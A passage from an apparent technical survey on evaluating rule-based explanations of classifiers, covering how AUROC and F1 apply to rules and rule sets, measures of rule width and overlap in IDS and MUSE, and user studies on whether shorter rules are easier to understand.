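AUROC needs a score for each case instead of a yes or no. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives it as a count over all pairs of one positive and one negative case:

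AUROC = (C + T/2) / (number of pairs)

C is the number of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, and T is the number of ties. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly classified as positive, as the threshold for a positive prediction changes. *Optimizing ROC Curves with a Sort-Based Surrogate Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2021) computes this area by adding up trapezoids between the points of the curve.

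The loan rule covers 24 of the 60 applicants for whom the black box predicts repayment, misses 36 and includes one predicted defaulter. Its F1 against the black box's predictions is 48/(48 + 1 + 36), or 0.56. Of the 65 applicants who actually repay, the rule covers 20 and misses 45, and it includes five who default, so its F1 against the true outcomes is 40/90, or 0.44.

For AUROC, the 25 covered applicants get a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The black box predicts that 60 applicants will repay and 40 will not, so there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs with one applicant from each group. The predicted repayer has the higher score in 936 pairs and the lower score in 36. The other 1,428 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (936 + 714)/2,400, or 0.69. The same calculation with the true outcomes gives 0.58.

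| Prediction | F1, black box | F1, true outcomes | AUROC, black box | AUROC, true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment for the 25 covered applicants, default for the rest | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Repayment for everyone | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The useless prediction in the bottom row gets the better F1 because F1 doesn't count defaulters who are correctly left out. F1 also depends on which class is positive. If default is the positive class, the loan rule's F1 against the black box rises from 0.56 to 0.68, while its AUROC stays the same. For a single rule, AUROC is the average of the share of positives covered (40 percent) and the share of negatives left out (97.5 percent), so it contains no information about ranking beyond that one split.

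### F1 for a simulated user's trust

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used F1 to test whether explanations help people decide which predictions to trust. They trained four kinds of black box on the book and DVD reviews from their other experiments. In each of 100 runs, they marked a random 25 percent of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognise these features and not want to rely on them. They labelled a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when the marked features were removed from the review, and trustworthy otherwise.

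The simulated user had to guess from the explanation alone whether each prediction was trustworthy. With LIME, the user removed the marked words from the explanation's linear model and distrusted the prediction if the linear model's answer changed. The user did the same with Parzen, which fits a smooth approximation to the whole black box. The greedy method and a list of random words have no weights, so with these the user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked word. The table gives the average F1 for trustworthy predictions, in percent.

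| Data | Black box | Random words | Parzen | Greedy | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Logistic regression | 14.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 96.6 |
| Books | Nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 94.5 |
| Books | Random forest | 14.7 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 96.2 |
| Books | Support vector machine | 14.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs | Logistic regression | 14.2 | 87.0 | 52.4 | 96.6 |
| DVDs | Nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 91.8 |
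| DVDs | Random forest | 14.5 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 96.1 |
| DVDs | Support vector machine | 14.4 | 87.3 | 55.1 | 95.6 |

LIME scores highest in every row, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that all the results are significant at the 1 percent level. The comparison with Parzen is the fairest because the user follows the same policy for both, and LIME leads Parzen by 2 to 13 points.

The low scores for random words and the greedy method are largely due to the stricter policy. If a quarter of all words are marked, ten random words will include no marked word only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the user rejects nearly every prediction. A user who trusted every prediction without reading explanations could do better. If half of the predictions were trustworthy, this user's F1 would be 67 percent, higher than any score for the greedy method. If 90 percent were trustworthy, it would be 95 percent,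 about the same as LIME's. The table has no row for such a user, so it's hard to say how much of LIME's F1 comes from its explanations.

### Turning a rule into a probability

A rule in IDS outputs a class but not the score that AUROC requires, so Lakkaraju and colleagues scored each case by the precision of the rule that decided its class. If the loan rule were part of a decision set trained on the 100 applicants, anyone it classified would get a repayment probability of 0.80.

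A small decision set can produce only a few different scores this way. The IDS model for the medical data has 12 rules and a default label, so it can give at most 13 different scores for any disease across about 150,000 patients. When a patient who has the disease and one who doesn't get the same score, the tie counts half, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. The paper also doesn't specify what score a patient gets for the five diseases that the deciding rule doesn't predict.

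Adding a rule can raise AUROC without changing any predictions. Suppose 18 of the 25 applicants with no past default and an income of 40,000 or less repay their loans. A second rule that predicts repayment for this group would give them a score of 0.72, and the remaining 50 applicants, of whom 27 repay, would get 0.54. AUROC against the true outcomes would rise from 0.58 to 0.63. With IDS's fallback, all 100 applicants get "repayment" both before and after the change, so F1 stays at 0.79. An ensemble of 50 trees can produce far more distinct scores than a dozen rules, and some of its advantage on AUROC may come from that alone.

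IDS also uses F1 to choose between rules. When several rules apply to a case, the one with the highest F1 on the training data determines the class and therefore the probability. This favours broad rules. In the same example, "if no past default, then repayment" is right for 38 of the 50 applicants it covers, a precision of 76 percent, and has an F1 of 0.66. The loan rule has a higher precision, 80 percent, but an F1 of only 0.44. The broad rule covers everyone the loan rule covers, so the loan rule would never be used if both were in the set. Its 25 applicants would get a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.80.

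### How well IDS predicts

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared IDS with seven other classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, ten times. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Method | Bail | Student | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CBA (decision lists) | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
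| CN2 (decision sets) | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

IDS scores higher than Bayesian decision lists and logistic regression on all three datasets, and lower than the other five methods. The gaps are small on bail and student records, where IDS was comparable with CBA, CN2 and decision trees in the paper's significance tests. On the medical data, it was slightly worse than those three methods. CN2, a much older rule learner, beats both tree ensembles on the medical data and beats the random forest on bail, although the paper says that the ensembles have the highest scores.

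These results are for an IDS tuned for high AUROC. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the seven weights in its objective by searching for the highest AUROC on a validation set, among settings that kept the rules few, short and mostly separate. When they removed the rewards for few and short rules, AUROC on the medical data rose from 61.19 to 63.64, slightly above the decision tree. Removing the reward for precision lowered it to 51.26, and removing the reward for recall lowered it to 53.38, both close to chance.

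The paper names F1 as its other measure of predictive performance but gives no F1 results. It refers readers to an extended technical report for a proof and tuning details, but doesn't indicate that the report contains F1 scores.

Outsiders can't easily recompute the AUROCs either. Filip and Kliegr (2019) wrote a faster implementation, *PyIDS*, and found that the original code had no prediction function and the original datasets were not public. They wrote the prediction step from the description in the 2016 paper. Like that paper, their software computes AUROC from the precision of the deciding rule, but it also has an option that scores a case 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Taken literally, this option would give a perfect classifier an AUROC of 0.5, because every case would score 1 and all pairs would tie.

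### Averaging over several classes

AUROC is defined for two classes, but the bail, student and medical datasets have four, three and six classes. Lakkaraju and colleagues computed AUROC for each class against all the others and averaged the results. They call this "micro-averaged AUC", but it is usually called a macro-average. A micro-average is a single AUROC computed over pooled entries from all the classes. Each case contributes one entry per class, positive for its true class and negative for the rest.

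The two can differ widely. Suppose that three classes make up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the cases, and a model ignores its input and always uses those shares as its class scores. Every case gets the same score for a given class, so each class's AUROC is 0.5, and so is their average. The pooled AUROC is 0.875, because the most common class always gets the highest score and is usually the right one. Anyone who trusted the label in the IDS paper and computed a true micro-average for a competing method could give that method a large, undeserved lead.

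A third option weights each class's AUROC by how common the class is. With AUROCs of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 for the same three classes, the weighted average is 0.775 and the plain average is 0.70. Yang and van Leeuwen, who develop a probabilistic kind of decision set, used the weighted average in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022). In the later version they switched to the plain average, which gives rare classes more influence.

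That later version, *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024), contains a much harsher test of IDS. Yang and van Leeuwen ran Filip and Kliegr's implementation of IDS on 31 public datasets and got results for 30. IDS scored below CN2 on 26, above it on three, and the same on one. The median gap was 13 points, compared with gaps of 1 to 4 points in 2016. On pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes, IDS had an AUROC of 0.520 and CN2 had 0.991.

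Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that IDS scores poorly because it chooses rules with very wide coverage, which are too coarse to separate the classes. Their setup may also have lowered its scores, since they ran IDS and the other competing methods with default settings, whereas the 2016 scores came from weights tuned for AUROC. Still, IDS was nearly as good as CN2 on three private datasets but far behind it on most of 30 public ones, so the 2016 paper's description of it as about as accurate as the state of the art is probably unwarranted.

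### Where the measures suit a local rule

A local rule explains one prediction and need not cover every other case of the same class, yet F1 penalises it for each one it misses. If the black box predicted repayment for all 25 applicants covered by the loan rule, the rule's precision would be 100 percent, but its F1 would be only 50/85, or 0.59. Its actual F1 of 0.56 is close to that maximum. A perfect rule that covered 10 of the 60 predicted repayers would have an F1 of 0.29. Ranking local rules by F1 therefore comes close to ranking them by coverage. Coverage limits AUROC in a similar way, to a maximum of 0.71 for a rule that covers 25 of the 60.

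F1 makes more sense for a set of rules meant to describe a class together than for a single rule. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) uses rules to predict whether an image has a particular visual feature. In its worked example, 4,000 of 7,203 images have the feature. One rule finds 2,900 of them with 31 false positives, and another finds the remaining 1,100 with 221. The paper reports precision (98.94 and 83.27 percent) and recall (72.5 and 27.5 percent) separately. The rules' F1 scores would be 0.84 and 0.41 individually but 0.97 together, because they apply to different images and together find all 4,000 with the feature.

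F1 can also suit a single local rule if the inputs are restricted to the rule's own neighbourhood, as in LORE's l-fidelity. Recall is then always 100 percent, so F1 gives the same ranking as precision and there is little reason to prefer F1.

Among recent explainers, CFIRE is the clearest case for reporting F1 because it builds a global set of rules. Müller and colleagues compared it with a selection of anchors limited to the same number of rules, on 14 datasets with 50 neural networks each. CFIRE had the higher average F1 on 13 datasets but the higher precision on only nine. On breast cancer data, the anchors had a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.70, while CFIRE had 0.92 and 0.88. The anchors were right more often where they applied but left many more cases unexplained. A follow-up, *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026), also reports F1,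 the number of rules, and how often rules for different classes conflict.

Papers on recent local explainers tend to report coverage and precision separately instead. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, had higher precision but lower coverage than Anchors on two benchmarks, a trade-off that a single F1 score would hide. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) measures coverage on test data and also reports precision (the share of covered cases that get the class being explained), which it calls "confidence".

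## Rule width, number of rules and overlap

A decision set with 400 rules of 15 predicates each could reproduce every prediction of a black box and still be too large for a loan officer to use. Papers on rule-based explainers therefore report how large their rule sets are and how much the rules overlap. Some of these measures can be computed from the rules alone, while others also require a dataset.

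### Definitions on the loan data

The loan rule, "if no past default and income over 40,000, then repayment", has two predicates. For a simple rule like this, Lakkaraju and colleagues called the number of predicates length in the IDS paper and width in the MUSE paper. For MUSE's two-level rules, average width counts the outer and inner predicates together, while maximum width counts them separately. A rule with three outer and four inner predicates therefore adds seven to the total used for the average but has a maximum width of four. The MUSE experiments limited maximum width to seven, which allowed rules with up to 14 predicates.

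The IDS paper scores a set of rules R on N cases with five measures:

- Number of rules, written |R|.
- Average length: the total number of predicates divided by |R|.
- Fraction uncovered: the share of cases that satisfy no rule.
- Fraction of classes: the share of classes that at least one rule predicts.
- Fraction overlap: the share of cases that satisfy both rules in a pair, averaged over all pairs.

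The last of these is

fraction overlap(R) = 2 / (|R| · (|R| − 1)) · Σ |cover(rᵢ) ∩ cover(rⱼ)| / N, summed over pairs with i < j

where cover(r) is the set of cases that satisfy rule r. The paper prints i ≤ j, which would also count each rule's overlap with itself. That must be a slip, because the score could then never reach the stated minimum of zero unless the rules covered nobody.

The three decision sets below all predict repayment for the 50 loan applicants with no past default and leave the other 50 uncovered.

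| Decision set (all rules predict repayment) | Rules | Average length | Fraction overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default | 1 | 1 | Undefined (no pairs) |
| No past default and income over 40,000; no past default | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| No past default and income over 40,000; no past default and income of 40,000 or less | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first set is clearly better than the other two. The second has shorter rules than the third but more overlap, so neither of them is better on both measures.

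A rule set can also be large even when its average rule is short. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared several rule extractors and found that the length of individual rules varied less between methods than the number of rules did. RuleFit had the most conditions in total on every dataset, although its individual rules were about as long as those of other methods. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists two sources of complexity that the IDS measures leave out: how many different attributes the rules use, and how many distinct values each predicate can take.

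### The IDS objective

IDS learns by maximising a weighted sum of seven terms, λ₁f₁ + … + λ₇f₇. It chooses from a list S of candidate conditions. In the experiments, each candidate held for at least 1 percent of the cases. L is the length of the longest candidate.

| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | \|S\| − number of rules | Few rules |
| f₂ | L · \|S\| − total number of predicates | Short rules |
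| f₃ | N · \|S\|² − overlap between rules for the same class | Separate rules |
| f₄ | N · \|S\|² − overlap between rules for different classes | Few conflicts |
| f₅ | Number of classes with at least one rule | A rule for every class |
| f₆ | N · \|S\| − wrongly covered cases, summed over rules | Precision |
| f₇ | Cases that at least one rule covers correctly | Recall |

The first five terms are similar but not identical to the measures the paper later uses to compare IDS with other methods. For example, f₂ uses the total number of predicates instead of the average per rule. Deleting the one-predicate rule from the second loan set would improve f₂, because the total would fall from three to two, but the average rule length would rise from 1.5 to 2.

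The weights are hard to set by hand because, as Filip and Kliegr point out, the terms are on different scales. With equal weights, one extra predicate is penalized as much as one extra case in an overlap. The medical dataset has about 150,000 patients, so an overlap of 1 percent between two rules would outweigh any plausible difference in length.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proved that their search can find a decision set whose expected score is at least about two fifths of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because large constants in the formulas give even an empty set a high score. With 100 applicants, two classes, ten candidate conditions, a maximum length of two and equal weights, a decision set with no rules scores 21,030, and no set can score more than 21,132. The empty set gets over 99 percent of the maximum, so a decision set can meet the guarantee without being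 any good.

In practice, the quality of the rules depended more on how the researchers tuned the weights. They accepted only settings that produced at most 15 rules, with an average length of at most 10, an overlap of at most 0.10, at most 15 percent of cases uncovered, and a rule for every class. IDS was therefore tuned to meet a limit on every measure used in the comparison before the comparison began.

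### IDS on the medical data

The paper gives these scores for the medical data.

| Method | Fraction overlap | Fraction uncovered | Average length | Rules | Fraction of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.17 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 0.00 | 0.18 | 8.46 | 11 | 0.67 |
| CBA (decision lists) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 8.60 | 32 | 1.00 |
| CN2 (decision sets) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 9.78 | 38 | 1.00 |

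IDS has by far the shortest rules, and only Bayesian decision lists have fewer rules. Those lists contain no rule for two rare blood cancers, which is a serious omission in a medical model. CN2's average of 9.78 predicates per rule depends partly on the researchers' cap of ten, which nearly all its rules must have reached. A lower cap would have improved CN2's score on length but might have reduced its accuracy.

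The overlap of 0.09 for IDS probably doesn't come from the published formula. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that the fallback or the tie-break decided at most 22 percent of cases on any dataset. On the medical data, 13 percent of patients satisfied no rule, which leaves at most 9 percent who satisfied more than one. The formula averages overlap over all pairs of rules, so it would give 0.09 only if every one of those patients satisfied all 12 rules. If each satisfied two, it would give about 0.001. The reported figure is more likely to be the share of patients who satisfied more than one rule. Anyone who applies the published formula to a new method will get a much lower number that isn't comparable with it.

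The researchers also removed parts of the objective and learned the rules again.

| Version | AUROC × 100 | Fraction overlap | Fraction uncovered | Average length | Rules | Fraction of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IDS | 61.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.17 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Without conciseness (f₁, f₂) | 63.64 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 6.88 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Without overlap (f₃, f₄) | 61.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 11 | 1.00 |
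| Without classes (f₅) | 59.28 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Without precision (f₆) | 51.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 3.19 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Without recall (f₇) | 53.38 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.18 | 11 | 1.00 |

IDS loses some accuracy by keeping its rules short. Removing the conciseness terms raised AUROC by about 2.5 points and more than doubled the average rule length, but added only two rules to the set. Overlap fell by more than half, presumably because longer rules cover fewer patients. The overlap terms did not reduce accuracy.

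Removing the precision term left more patients uncovered, which the paper explains by saying that the term rewards coverage. But the precision term, f₆, is highest when the rules cover nobody. The recall term does reward coverage, yet removing it hardly changed the share of patients left uncovered.

### How to count a decision list

Because a rule in a decision list applies only where the earlier rules don't, Lakkaraju and colleagues add the predicates of every earlier rule to its length. Consider this list for the lender:

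1. If no past default and income over 40,000, then repayment.
2. Else if owns a home and has no other loans, then repayment.
3. Else if unemployed and under 25, then default.
4. Else repayment.

The final "else" doesn't count as a rule. The three rules before it have two predicates each, so their average length is 2 as written. Under the IDS convention their lengths are 2, 4 and 6, and the average is 4. Under that convention, a list of k rules with m predicates each has an average length of m(k + 1)/2, so its score worsens as the list grows even if every new rule is short.

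This convention can reverse a comparison. The IDS paper prints a decision set and a decision list learned from the same medical data. As written, the rules average 2.57 predicates in the set and 1.67 in the list. Under the IDS convention, the list's average rises to 6.67.

There is a good argument for counting this way. The third rule in the printed list predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A reader who applied that rule alone would mislabel anyone in that group who is also at risk of depression, because an earlier rule gives those patients a different label. In the paper's user study, participants often forgot the earlier rules. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, left decision lists out of their study because finding a minimal explanation from one is computationally hard.

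However, someone who wants a prediction for one applicant can stop at the first rule that fits. If most applicants satisfy the first rule, most readers will check two predicates, and an average of 4 overstates their work. The convention also counts more of the reader's work for lists than for sets. To be sure what the 12-rule IDS model predicts for a patient, a reader has to check that no other rule applies and wins the tie-break. That could mean reading all 38 or so predicates, but the average of 3.17 doesn't include this checking.

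The IDS convention is reasonable for readers who want to know what a single rule means, but poor for those who want to apply the model to a case. Papers should report both counts, since this is easy to do.

The published figures don't consistently follow the convention either. Under it, even a list of 32 rules with one predicate each would average 16.5, but the table gives CBA's 32 rules an average of 8.60, so CBA's predicates must have been counted in some other way. This affects the paper's claim that IDS has up to 63 percent shorter rules than decision-list learners, because the 63 percent figure matches the comparison with CBA.

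The final "else" causes a similar problem for coverage. The IDS paper treats the cases that reach it as uncovered, which is why Bayesian decision lists leave 18 percent of cases uncovered in the table. The MUSE paper treats those cases as covered, so every decision list has full coverage by definition.

### Fidelity at a given width

A rule's width is hard to judge without knowing how much fidelity the extra predicates add. In the MUSE experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted fidelity against the number of rules and against the average number of predicates per rule, using explanations of a five-layer neural network trained on depression records. MUSE and IDS had the best trade-off between fidelity and number of rules. MUSE also had the best trade-off between fidelity and width, reaching about 80 percent fidelity with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the other methods needed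 at least 20.

The plots showed MUSE, IDS, Bayesian decision lists and LIME-DS, a variant of LIME that the researchers built for the comparison. LIME's linear models have no rules to count, so LIME-DS fits a small decision set around each input. This is a reasonable way to plot LIME on the same axes, but the results are weak evidence about the LIME that people use.

The overlap comparison excludes LIME because LIME doesn't specify which inputs each local model applies to, so the inputs on which two local models overlap can't be counted. For MUSE and IDS, overlap was between 1 and 2 percent.

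MUSE's counting method puts it at a disadvantage on width because it counts a subgroup's outer predicates again for every inner rule. A subgroup with two outer predicates and three inner rules of two predicates each has eight written predicates, but MUSE counts 12. MUSE's lead over IDS therefore can't come from a count that favors MUSE. Its lead over Bayesian decision lists is less certain, because the MUSE paper doesn't specify whether it added the predicates of earlier rules, as the IDS paper did.

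Another test simulated users who choose the features that define the subgroups. Over 100 random choices, MUSE's explanations had 22 percent fewer rules than those of an adapted IDS at the same fidelity, and their rules were 18 percent narrower. Against adapted Bayesian decision lists, the figures were 38 and 26 percent. Some of the reduction in rules was to be expected, because the adapted methods had to build a separate model for every combination of the chosen features' values, while MUSE could choose its own subgroups.

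### Same meaning, different width

A rule's width depends on what a paper counts as one predicate. "Income over 40,000 and income at most 80,000" is two predicates, while "income between 40,000 and 80,000" is one, though both describe the same people. Rewriting a rule this way can therefore change its width without changing its predictions. Filip and Kliegr's example rules use ranges, such as an age between 20 and 30, while the rules printed in the IDS paper use single thresholds.

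Binning can also increase the number of rules without changing their average width. Suppose the lender's data records income only in bands: up to 40,000, 40,000 to 60,000, 60,000 to 80,000, and over 80,000. The loan rule then becomes three rules, one for each of the upper three bands, and their average width is still 2.

This matters less within a single experiment if all the methods use the same candidates. In the 2016 comparison, IDS, Bayesian decision lists and CBA all took theirs from the Apriori algorithm. Across papers, though, a difference of one predicate may reflect only how the researchers prepared the data.

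Rules can also contain redundant predicates, which Siala and colleagues divide into two kinds. A locally redundant predicate follows from the rest of its own rule, like "income over 30,000" in a rule that also requires an income over 40,000. A globally redundant predicate is unnecessary because of other rules. In the third loan set, one rule predicts repayment for applicants without a default who earn over 40,000, and the other does the same for those who earn 40,000 or less. Dropping "income over 40,000" from the first rule would add only applicants whom the second rule already covers.

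To measure how common this is, they trained models on public datasets and used a logic solver to test each predicate for redundancy, treating each path through a decision tree as a rule. The analysis finished within an hour for 175 classification trees from the widely used scikit-learn library. All of them had globally redundant predicates, which made up a third of the predicates on average. Redundancy was less common in trees from a tool that searches for optimal trees, where 135 of 177 had globally redundant predicates, averaging 10 percent of the predicates.

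A width of six may therefore include two predicates that the reader could ignore. The reader can't always delete both, since one may be redundant only while the other is there. Deleting a globally redundant predicate can also create overlap. In the third loan set, deleting one would lower the average length from 2 to 1.5 but raise the overlap from 0 to 0.25.

### Overlap among possible inputs

IDS and MUSE measure overlap on a dataset, so two rules overlap only if a recorded case satisfies both. Siala and colleagues check whether any possible input could satisfy both, and they call the overlap negative if the rules predict different classes. Suppose one rule predicts repayment for applicants with no past default and an income over 40,000, and another predicts default for applicants under 20 with two mortgages. Even if none of the lender's 100 applicants satisfies both, the next one could,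 and the rules would then contradict each other.

About half of all pairs of rules for different classes overlapped in this way with Orange, a toolkit that learns decision sets, and 99 percent did with Boomer. Because of this overlap, a reader can't take any one Boomer rule as the reason for a prediction. The overlap isn't a fault in Boomer's predictions, since Boomer combines the votes of many rules by design.

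They also repeated the experiments from the Anchors paper on the adult, recidivism and lending data, generating anchors for all the validation cases. Between 0.25 and 9.38 percent of the pairs of anchors with different predictions conflicted. For a neural network on the adult data, 597 distinct anchors produced 3,212 conflicting pairs. A person who satisfies both anchors in a conflicting pair has two incompatible explanations. The conflict doesn't prove that either anchor misses its precision target, because an anchor is allowed to be wrong 5 percent of the time.

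These percentages can't be compared with the 1 to 2 percent reported for MUSE, because they are shares of rule pairs and the MUSE figure is presumably a share of cases. The solver also uses only basic facts about numbers, such as that a length of 17 can't be over 30. Unless someone adds a constraint, it treats an unemployed applicant with a high salary as possible, so some of the conflicts may involve people who don't exist.

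### One score for lists, sets and trees

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a complexity score, CREP, that works for all three formats:

CREP = Σ (conditions in rule r) × (share of training cases that rule r decides)

The score is the number of conditions behind a prediction, averaged over cases. In a decision list, the count for a rule includes the conditions of all earlier rules, as it does in IDS. In an unordered set, only the final "else" includes the conditions of the other rules.

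Suppose the first three rules in the lender's list decide 25, 20 and 15 percent of applicants, and the final "else" decides the remaining 40 percent. CREP is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.40 × 6 = 4.6. If the same rules formed an unordered set and never overlapped, CREP would be 3.6. The list's disadvantage is much smaller than under the IDS convention, where the averages are 4 and 2. If the list's first rule decided 70 percent of applicants, and the other two rules and the "else" decided 10 percent each, the list's CREP would fall to 3.0, but its IDS average would still be 4.

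The ranking of methods on ten public datasets depended on the measure used. RuleCOSI+, which produces decision lists, had the fewest rules on many of the datasets but a higher CREP than other methods. Re-RX with J48graft, which the paper recommends, had slightly more rules than most methods but a much lower CREP.

CREP addresses the main objection to the IDS convention by giving little weight to rules that few cases reach. This also means a rare, important rule can be very long and barely affect the score, although the paper also defines a version that averages over classes. The paper shows that CREP agrees with the researchers' own reading of two rule sets, but it doesn't test whether people make fewer mistakes with rule sets that score lower.

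### Do people understand shorter rules better?

All these measures are based on the assumption that smaller rule sets are easier to understand. The evidence for it is mixed, partly because researchers use "understand" to mean different things. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates comprehensibility (how accurately people can apply a model to new cases) from plausibility (how readily they accept it).

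They tested plausibility with 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. Crowdworkers made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible. The table shows the rank correlation between length and preference, where a positive number means people preferred longer rules. The second column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which participants first had to show they understood "and" to mean that both conditions must hold. The paper reports this second correlation only for cities and mushrooms, the two topics with a clear preference in the first round.

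| Topic | Correlation | Correlation after the test on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People didn't prefer shorter rules on any topic, and they clearly preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. For cities, the preference vanished once participants had passed the test, so it may have come from reading "and" as widening a group instead of narrowing it. For mushrooms, most of the preference remained, perhaps because a rule that mentions gills, stalk, ring and spores seems to reflect more knowledge than one that mentions only smell.

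In another experiment, on the film rules, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Their preferences then correlated with precision (0.24) but not significantly with coverage (−0.08). This is a reason to be careful when showing people narrow rules with high precision, because they may not notice how few cases the rules cover.

Studies of comprehensibility give more support to small models. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues' review, Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models, and Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between size and comprehensibility for decision trees in 2016. But the review also describes a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 100 students rated larger models as easier to understand when the topic was familiar (labour contracts)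 and harder when it was unfamiliar (contact lenses). In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most controlled test of decision sets. The researchers wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and tested sets of 2, 5 and 10 rules. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Going by the paper's p-values, this effect was statistically significant only in the medical version, although the researchers write that it was the food version. The number of rules had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants had been told to put accuracy first.

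Lage and colleagues lengthened the "then" part of each rule, because people could scan the "if" part quickly, so their experiment didn't test rule width as IDS defines it. They also tested a common way of shortening rules, which is to name a combination of conditions. A lender could define "good standing" as no past default and an income over 40,000, and the loan rule would then have a width of 1. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules used named combinations than when the conditions were written out in full. Each additional combination, named or not, added about six seconds, far more than an extra rule did.

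Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect on speed or accuracy.

Two other studies bear on length less directly. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) tested lists of reasons for a meeting schedule rather than classification rules. Participants preferred explanations that cited two people's preferences to ones that cited three or four, and the preference was stronger against four. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 people on decision-tree rules and linear weights. People predicted the model's output less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, although a rule's width is the same in both cases. Having to recall the weights did not lower accuracy.

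## Visual inspection and tests with people

The easiest way to evaluate an explainer is to look at a few of its explanations and decide whether they make sense. Many papers print such examples, and some offer no other evidence. Other researchers give people explanations and measure what those people can do with them.

### A guitar, a Labrador and a beagle

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explained how Inception, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a dog with a guitar. The network's three most probable labels were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). For each label, the explanation showed the patches of the photograph that supported it and greyed out the rest. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted its fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that an explanation like this increases trust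 in the network even though its top label is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable.

One photograph is weak evidence for that conclusion. The picture shows that LIME gave weight to the fretboard, but not that the network relied on it. A direct test would have been to cover the fretboard and check whether the probability of "electric guitar" fell.

The Anchors paper has a similar example with some extra evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor for the label "beagle" made up of several parts of the dog, then kept those parts and pasted other pictures over the rest. The Inception network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90 percent for some bizarre images, including a dog under water and a dog with a human body. These are actual predictions, so they show that the network can recognise a beagle without its legs. But the figure includes only images that kept the label, so a reader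 can't tell how often that happened.

### What a few examples can show

A single example can reveal a flaw in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They confirmed the problem by checking the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

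An anchor revealed a different flaw in a system that answers questions about images. For one photograph, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

A few examples are weak evidence of an explainer's typical quality, especially if the researchers picked them. Even a random selection can easily miss a common fault. For 7.5 percent of the bank customers in the german dataset, LORE's tree did not reproduce the black box decision it was explaining. Someone who read five randomly chosen explanations would have a 68 percent chance of seeing none of these failures (0.925⁵).

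Looking at examples also can't distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects what the model does, from a plausible one, which merely fits what people expect. Suppose a lender's black-box model refuses an applicant because of her postcode. An explanation that lists her low income and a past default would be wrong but look sensible to a loan officer, while the correct explanation, her postcode, would look like a malfunction.

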